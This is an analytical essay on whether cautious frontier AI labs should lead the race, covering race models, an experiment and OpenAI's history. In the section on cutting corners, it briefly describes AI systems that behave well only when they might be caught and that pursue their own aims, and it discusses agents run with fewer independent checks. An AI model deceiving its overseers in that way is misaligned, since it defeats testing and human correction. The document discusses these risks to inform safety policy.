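# Should careful, scrutinised developers lead in AI? Competition, caution and accountability among the leading labs

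## The argument that careful developers should lead

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People in the field call these companies frontier developers or leading labs. Some of their leaders have warned for years that AI could do enormous harm, either through misuse or through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They usually justify building it anyway by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI even if they don't, so the first to do so should be cautious, law-abiding organisations scrutinised by the public, regulators and investors. Critics answer that these organisations gain from racing, that their presence speeds up the race, and that the scrutiny is weaker than they claim.

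Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its own existence a calculated bet. In a statement that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused labs should be at the frontier, because developers less focused on safety would otherwise hold that ground. The bet has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not a given developer takes part.
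2. It matters who builds it first.
3. Developers differ in how careful they are.
4. A developer at the front can do more for safety than one behind.
5. Law, public attention and investors keep the developer at the front careful.

The claim that someone will build AI anyway can mean that nobody can stop AI, or only that one company's withdrawal would not stop the rest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) disputes the broader claim. He writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. This objection does not refute the narrower claim, which is all a single company needs when deciding whether to take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on something close to the narrower claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the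 benefits or puts the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers.

Whether it matters who leads depends on how hard safety turns out to be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a spectrum from a world where existing techniques nearly suffice, and almost any developer will avoid catastrophe, to one where safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced systems, however careful they are. A developer's care decides the outcome only between these extremes, where catastrophe is plausible and a large effort can prevent it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) places the world in that range. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds and says the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than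 he argues for it, and says Anthropic's strategy makes sense only on this assumption.

Mission statements are little help in telling which developers are more careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, collects those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and all four companies promise AI that is safe, reliable or responsible.

Anthropic gives four reasons why safety work has to be done near the frontier. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow, and if large models are dangerous, proving it will require studying them. These are good reasons for a developer not to fall far behind, but none of them is a reason to be first.

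### Races and leads

Race dynamics are the ways in which rivalry to be first changes how much care each developer takes. Felstead treats them as a collective action problem in which all the developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a developer that may cause a catastrophe if it moves too fast, or may let someone less cautious cause one if it moves too slowly.

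By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, and in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin he rejected the common view that everyone in AI wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is wrong and all the developers would privately like to slow down, a verifiable agreement would let them do so, and it would matter less which of them was ahead. But if some see little danger and want to go fast, they have no reason to sign, and one careful company staying out of the race would do little to change their behaviour.

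Experts outside the companies see the race itself as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to assess 24 AI risks over three rounds, and the specialists could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the top risk. The panel estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, the estimate was between 5% and 10%. These figures are averaged beliefs that nobody can calibrate. The definition of "catastrophic" was also uneven, since either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses would meet it.

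A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, measured in capability or in months. It can be hard to pin down, because a developer may be well ahead at writing software and level with its rivals at everything else. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) discusses the rivalry between the United States and China and asks which capabilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long. The same questions apply to companies.

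### Karnofsky's careful project

The best-known statement of what a careful leader might do is a few paragraphs near the end of Karnofsky's (2023) blog post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. He imagines an AI company "months ahead of all of the competition". Such a company could put its money, its best people and its own AI systems into safety research and publish the results for everyone. It could design tests for signs of danger, and warn the world if its own models showed them. It could buy its rivals, or give them a share of its profits in return for enough control to keep them from deploying dangerous systems. It could also lobby for enforced standards with the credibility of a market leader. Karnofsky thought that a company that was only one of several leaders could do much of this too. He has disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

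He saw the problem with the idea himself. The project needs "two arguably contradictory properties", carefulness and success, and most of what he wanted a careful company to do differs from what a company would do if it only wanted to stay ahead.

In the discussion under *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that every company will think it can be the careful one and will take this as a further reason to keep building more capable systems. The reader added that it isn't clear how a company would know when to stop building and spend its resources on safety. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory choose a reasonable moment, but that in practice much work remained to make a pause likely, including work on safety standards.

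That reply did not resolve the first half of the objection. An argument that every competitor can apply to itself gives none of them a reason to hold back. To single out one developer, the argument's defenders need evidence of care that a less careful rival could not produce just as well.

### Three versions of the argument

"Careful developers should lead" can stand for at least three plans, and people on both sides of the dispute slide between them.

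One plan is for a careful developer to reach some decisive level of capability before anyone else and then use its systems to protect the world from worse ones. This works only if such a level exists, the developer makes its system safe while working at full speed, and the people in charge use their power well when few others could make them. Karnofsky suggested that a few months' head start might amount to technology effectively hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. He feared this of authoritarian governments, but a private company would have the same advantage. Amodei says Anthropic's plan does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he does reason this way about countries.

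A developer can also lead by example, by showing that good practice is compatible with commercial success. Rivals then copy the practice because recruits and customers prefer it, which Anthropic calls the race to the top. This works only if rivals can see the practice and afford it, and if they copy the caution at least as readily as the speed. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from behind, though with less force, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from those concessions. He argues that if the standard at the "top" is still far too low, a company that runs both this race and the race for speed has made a poor trade, because it draws its rivals into both.

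The remaining plan is for a developer to get some months ahead, then use that time to test, repair and wait. This requires a long enough lead, owners willing to give it up, and managers who recognise when to do so. The extra time must also be useful. Amodei argues in his September essay that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. On that reasoning, a lead is most useful late in the race, when a developer also has the most to lose by giving it up.

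The plans call for different conduct. A developer that means to finish first keeps as much of its lead as it can, one that means to use its lead to be cautious later has to give some of it up by slowing down, and one that leads by example may not need a lead at all. When a company defends its speed by citing its example or its future caution, it is worth checking which plan it is following.

### What cutting corners means

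Cutting corners means skipping, shortening or weakening safety work to move faster. Before a release, a frontier developer typically tests whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into computers, whether it deceives its users or pursues aims of its own, and whether its safeguards hold when testers try to defeat them. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's safety framework, which underlies these tests, is its published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of capability. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

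In February 2023, according to the research group AI Impacts (2023), OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In March, Anthropic announced that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

A developer can save time on these precautions in many ways, such as giving testers days instead of weeks, testing an earlier version of the model than the one it sells, leaving out the outside evaluator, or rewriting its framework when a model is about to cross a threshold. It can also give its AI systems more freedom with fewer checks. In the LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky compared two ways of using a capable system. One separates planning from execution and has someone independent assess the results. The other gives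 the system a goal and a computer and lets it act on its own. He expected the second to be quicker, and therefore to create "a constant temptation to skimp on independent checks".

Pressure from customers will correct only the faults they notice. If a chatbot insults people or invents facts about a product, its maker is embarrassed at once and trains the fault out. But a system that has learned to behave well only when it might be caught would sell just as well as a safe one. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping well enough to look clean.

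Most of the potential harm from AI falls on people who had no say in how it was developed. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks. The specialists judged developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, the most responsible for dealing with those risks. A developer that skips a week of testing gets the full benefit of the time saved but bears only a fraction of the risk.

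### Three kinds of scrutiny

Outside pressure is supposed to close that gap. Statutes can require tests or disclosures beforehand, and liability can make a developer pay for damage afterwards. Liability is a weaker threat than it may seem. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, AI developers in the United States are generally liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. The field is young and has few such precautions.

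Public attention works through reputation. Journalists, researchers, customers and prospective employees read what a developer publishes, and they can take their praise, money or labour elsewhere. The weakness is that the developer writes its own system card. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, urges companies to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for high-risk decisions. A LessWrong commenter on the piece thought that answering to "the public" tends to backfire because people misread a statement, the organisation says less next time, and eventually only its press office speaks. The commenter preferred a small group of trusted people who look closely. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices, are close to this, and in September 2026 Anthropic committed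 to accepting them.

A disaster could destroy investors' money. They can question managers and, depending on the shares they hold, vote for board members. But they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to others, and delays also cost them money. Some developers have therefore chosen an unusual legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This lets directors choose caution over profit, but it doesn't determine how often they will.

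### Objections and test cases

Critics say that the leaders have their own reasons to race. Quartz, for example, remarks that Amodei warns of the trillions of dollars at stake while helping to lead the gold rush. Critics also say that one more strong competitor makes all the others hurry, whatever its intentions, and that a company's description of itself is no evidence of care. This last point applies to everything quoted here from Anthropic and OpenAI, so what the companies did needs separate proof.

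Eight cases put the premises to the test.

- Formal models of races, together with an experiment, test whether rivalry makes cautious players take more risks and whether a lead lets them take fewer.
- OpenAI's history tests whether a developer whose founders meant it to be the careful one can remain so once it needs vast sums of money.
- Anthropic's history tests whether rivals copy a leader's safety practices, its speed, or both.
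- Shortened safety tests and the agent incidents of 2026 test whether leading developers cut corners under pressure, and whether outsiders find out in time.
- The attempt to slow development in autumn 2026 tests whether a developer with a lead will spend it.
- Anthropic's stock market listing tests whether investors reinforce caution or wear it down.
- Laws, regulators and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, test how much of a developer's care anyone can enforce.
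- The proposal that a careful developer should stop tests the premise on which the others rest, that someone else would build the same thing anyway.

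## How rivalry affects caution in models and in an experiment

The argument for careful leadership assumes that a developer in front can be more cautious than one behind. Whether it can depends on what its rivals do when it slows down, a problem researchers were modelling before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. All the assumptions in their models are explicit, so readers can see when a lead helps, although the models can't predict what a particular company will do.

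### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

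A team scores 1 if it wins safely, and every team scores 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins so long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

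Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. So the follower undercuts the leader whenever

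s − D > (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s > D/e, so the leader loses the race if its safety level is above D/e.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the leader wins but has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance to 20%. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, but they derive the limit D/e from the follower's decision, so e is the follower's enmity. A leader can therefore be safer if it is further ahead or if its rival minds less about losing, but its own good intentions don't raise the limit.

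This gives some support to Karnofsky's suggestion that a careful leader might offer its rivals a share of its profits. A rival with a share has less to lose if the leader wins. Cutting the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would let a leader with a lead of 0.1 raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4, as much as doubling its lead would.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

The rest of the paper covers how dangerous a race is on average, before anyone knows who will be ahead. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions. As µ approaches zero, no team takes any precautions in the only equilibrium.

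For µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

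The authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Knowing only one's own capability can be better or worse than knowing everybody's, depending on µ and e.

A careful developer that enters a race adds a team, which in most of these cases raises the danger. The model can't show whether the newcomer's carefulness offsets that added danger, since all its teams have the same motives. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust or agreeing on common aims to reduce enmity, and encouraging groups to merge.

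### When a careful leader should let its rival win

Armstrong and his co-authors do not consider a leader that can bind itself in advance. The following extension uses their payoffs but is not in their paper.

If the leader doesn't care who wins and can credibly commit to complete safety before the follower chooses, the follower can win with a safety level just under 1 − D. It has no reason to go lower, since it doesn't want a disaster either. With a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety level is about 0.9, which leaves about a 10% chance of disaster. If the leader had instead insisted on winning against a follower with e = 0.5, the winner's safety level would have been 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%.

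The leader doesn't have to be selfless to prefer this. If its own enmity is also 0.5, a rival's victory at safety 0.9 is worth 0.45 to it, while its own victory at safety 0.2 is worth only 0.2. The two options are worth the same at a lead of 0.2, and a leader further ahead than that does better by winning.

The leader's ability to bind itself matters. Without a commitment, a leader that sees a follower about to win with a safety level of 0.9 realises that it could win instead at almost 1.0. That would be safer, so even a leader that doesn't care who wins will want to do it. The follower responds by cutting its precautions a little more, and the leader again finds that it can win while being safer by 0.1. This continues until the leader is at 0.2 and the follower at 0.1. At every step the leader is right that the world is better off if it wins rather than its rival, but acting on this each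 time leads to an 80% chance of disaster.

The case for leading holds again if the rival would be careless even without competition. Suppose the rival doesn't believe in the danger and will choose a safety level of 0.1 whatever anyone else does. If the leader gives way, the winning AI will have a safety level of 0.1. If the leader races, it can win with a level just under 0.2. So it should race, though it improves safety only by the size of its lead. The strength of the argument for careful leaders therefore depends on how rivals would behave without competition. If Karnofsky is right that some people in AI don't want to slow down, some rivals might be careless even then.

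### Two firms and a shared disaster

Real companies adjust their safety level as they see what their rivals release, rather than choosing it once. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow for this.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both stop, there is no further risk, and they keep earning from what they have already built. If the danger is small compared with the profits from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. The paper opens with an example of this attitude from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support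 a pause that every competitor joined, and said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that it would be very hard to enforce.

When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than a firm would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Removing competition doesn't remove the risk, because a monopolist still advances as long as the extra profit seems worth the danger.

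Outcomes are worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If they learn slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms will very probably stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and a little more transparency can make matters worse because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

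In this model, a reputation for being willing to stop is much more useful to a developer than private caution, because a rival that believes the developer is willing to stop is more likely to stop as well.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research and public institutions improve at a steady speed g, which is lower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, and the danger usually grows as the firm moves further beyond that point. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" here means that the firms advance together at speed g.

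What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last. Growing faster is worth more to the firms than the safety they would get by holding back.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
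- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

A careful leader would have the most to offer in the middle range. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls within it. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if the leader slows down against a rival that will always race, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of about 1.5% is enough for the leader to reject the slowdown.

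In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and once they are level both advance at the safe speed. The leader may first race further ahead for a while, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting. So a firm that races far ahead now and plans to be cautious later may find that pausing is no longer worthwhile.

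These firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. In this model, then, a leader's values can make it more willing to slow down, whereas in the 2013 model they did not raise the level of safety at which it could win.

The September paper also covers secrecy. Suppose a new model stays hidden inside a firm for a time L before its release. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe speed will be (1 − g)L ahead by the time the rival finds out. In the middle range, if the hazard has a low enough ceiling, pacing lasts only when L is short. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting on models before their release.

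This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that more information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to one another. They can learn only that the race is close, which tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can react can also use information to match a rival's slowdown and respond if the rival cheats. Leading labs do react to each other, so the newer result is probably the better guide. The most important information for a developer is whether its rival is holding back, so publishing only how capable each company's models are could still make everyone hurry.

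### How many competitors, and how strong the pressure is

Both of these papers model two firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what happens as the number grows. Their firms are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, and each must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

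This is a problem for anyone who founds a company to be the careful one. But the paper also finds that mergers, ways for firms to commit themselves, and the entry of a cautious public competitor can help in some conditions. A public project doesn't have to please investors, so the finding about a public competitor doesn't necessarily apply to a private company with good intentions.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how strongly competition pushes developers to hurry. In the model, three equal labs pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and always spends 5% on safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so going slower usually lowers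 the total risk.

The paper asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. The answer has three parts:

- Discounting, meaning that the lab prefers earlier profits to later ones, adds 0.25% a month.
- The hazard externality adds 0.50%. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own third of the damage from the risk it adds.
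- The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5%.

Together these come to about 8.3% a month. A common rule, set to maximise the three labs' joint payoff, would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Gan's calibration turns these numbers into the following outcomes:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
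| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, then worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The 7.5% is what discounting and the hazard externality left unexplained, so it would have been large for any fast race that those two forces were too weak to explain. It therefore can't be evidence that competition for customers is the main reason companies hurry.

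The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality eliminates only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

Gan calculates what would happen in the model if one lab led by example. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab adding little risk of its own. The chance would be about 61% if the others hadn't slowed down, so their response accounts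 for only about four percentage points. With a smaller prize or more labs, rivals might even respond to mild restraint by speeding up.

More safety work also helps less than one would expect. When every lab in the model raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing becomes less dangerous, so the labs race harder. The risk falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

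In this model, the labs race because each has a chance of getting ahead. They would also slow to the common-rule pace if each of them published every capability finding immediately, because none could then gain a lead. Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

### An experiment with pairs of players

These models describe what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Many failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

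Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both played safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

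The winner, but not the loser, also risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the proportion of the winner's moves that had been unsafe. So a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

These rules reward players for making a few unsafe moves. A player earns at most about 22 points over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, so the prize of 100 matters far more. Two players who always play safe get half the prize each. But in a nine-round race in the 90% group, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

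The researchers registered two predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the 90% group played unsafe 56.4% of the time on average and the 60% group 55.8%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they would play, but they did not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe 64.0% of the time, so raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% reduced unsafe play by less than eight percentage points. One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.

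The finding in the paper's title comes from later, exploratory analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at what had happened just before each choice, and the clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, depending on the other factors included. The regression they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others, gives a factor of only about 1.3, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may reflect certain pairs playing more aggressively throughout.

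The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move (p = 0.113). After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were further ahead were if anything more likely to play unsafe again. In simpler regressions that give race position the same effect in every situation, being ahead is also associated with slightly more unsafe play, possibly because players get ahead by making unsafe moves. The title therefore overstates the result, which suggests only that people who had been playing safe were more tempted to stop when they were behind.

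The researchers also built a simulation in which players adopt strategies that earn more. When the maximum risk is low, always playing unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. The simulation matched the differences between the groups best when its players chose almost at random, so it adds little to the evidence.

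### From players to companies

The experiment can't show that rivalry makes people careless, because everyone in it had a rival. To test that, some participants would have to play alone or for a prize that didn't depend on coming first. Players also took the lead through their own choices rather than being assigned it, and people who take an early lead may already be less cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits and warn that their results show associations rather than causation.

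Another difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, who lost their earnings, while an AI company would bear only part of the damage from a disaster. The company therefore has less reason to be careful than the players had. But a disaster that ruined every company would give each of them a reason to let a safer rival win, which no player had. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

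The players were also strangers making quick decisions for a few pounds, and 44% of them were from South Africa. They couldn't talk, merge, sign an agreement or appeal to a regulator. Companies can do all of these things, and they have boards, lawyers and employees who might object to an unsafe decision. They also have investors and far more money at stake. Copying a rival is common in many kinds of repeated games, so that finding is the most likely to apply to companies, though the size of the effect will probably differ.

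The formal models have a different problem because nobody can measure their inputs. Nobody can convert a lead in months into the D of the 2013 model, or tell whether that lead is large enough for complete safety. Another problem is that developers in the models must give up speed to gain safety. A long round of testing before a release does slow a developer down, but some safety work also improves the product, and a company would do that work even in a tight race.

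Even so, the models are useful for judging a company's claim that it must lead in order to be safe. The claim depends on what its closest rival would do if the company visibly slowed down. If the rival would also slow down, the company should find a way to commit itself to slowing down. If the rival would be reckless in any case, staying ahead makes sense. An experiment could help to test how rivals respond by giving one randomly chosen player a head start and letting that player announce a slowdown. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in future versions of the game.

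## OpenAI: a company founded to be the careful developer

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was founded on the argument that careful developers should go first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and which would obey and "aggressively support" all regulation. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it from the court record.

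The founders planned several safeguards in messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever the best use wasn't obvious. He also proposed that the researchers' pay should not depend on what they built. In November he said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

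OpenAI's founders were also racing from the first day. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months.

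Musk objected to DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was worried about who would hold the power, which is a separate question from who would test their systems more carefully. By September 2017 the founders had similar worries about one another. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that the company they were planning together could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and he left the board in February 2018.

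### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI said in its April 2018 Charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the 2013 race model, a leader that cares more about safety than about winning would benefit from such a promise, provided its rivals believed it.

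The Charter names nobody to judge whether the condition holds, so by default OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values, was careful enough and was likely to build AGI first. If it concluded that all three were true, it would have to give up its own project. It would also have to estimate the competitor's chances without seeing its unreleased models.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, and it hasn't explained why not. It could honestly have concluded that none did. A company has nobody to assist while it believes it is ahead, and if it falls behind, it can always find fault with the leader's safety work. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic is the kind of project the clause describes. But Anthropic would have to want the help. Antitrust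 law is another obstacle. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter labs from cooperating on safety.

OpenAI was more precise about what counted as AGI when money depended on it. Under their partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes to this arrangement. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. They changed the terms again in April 2026, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI never announced a comparable test or an outside panel for its promise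 to assist a rival.

It is unclear whether that promise still holds. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April, set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But OpenAI's website still carried the full Charter in June, and the company had agreed to keep using the Charter's principles, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Altman also wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment than stepping aside, because a company can cooperate with a rival temporarily while still intending to beat it.

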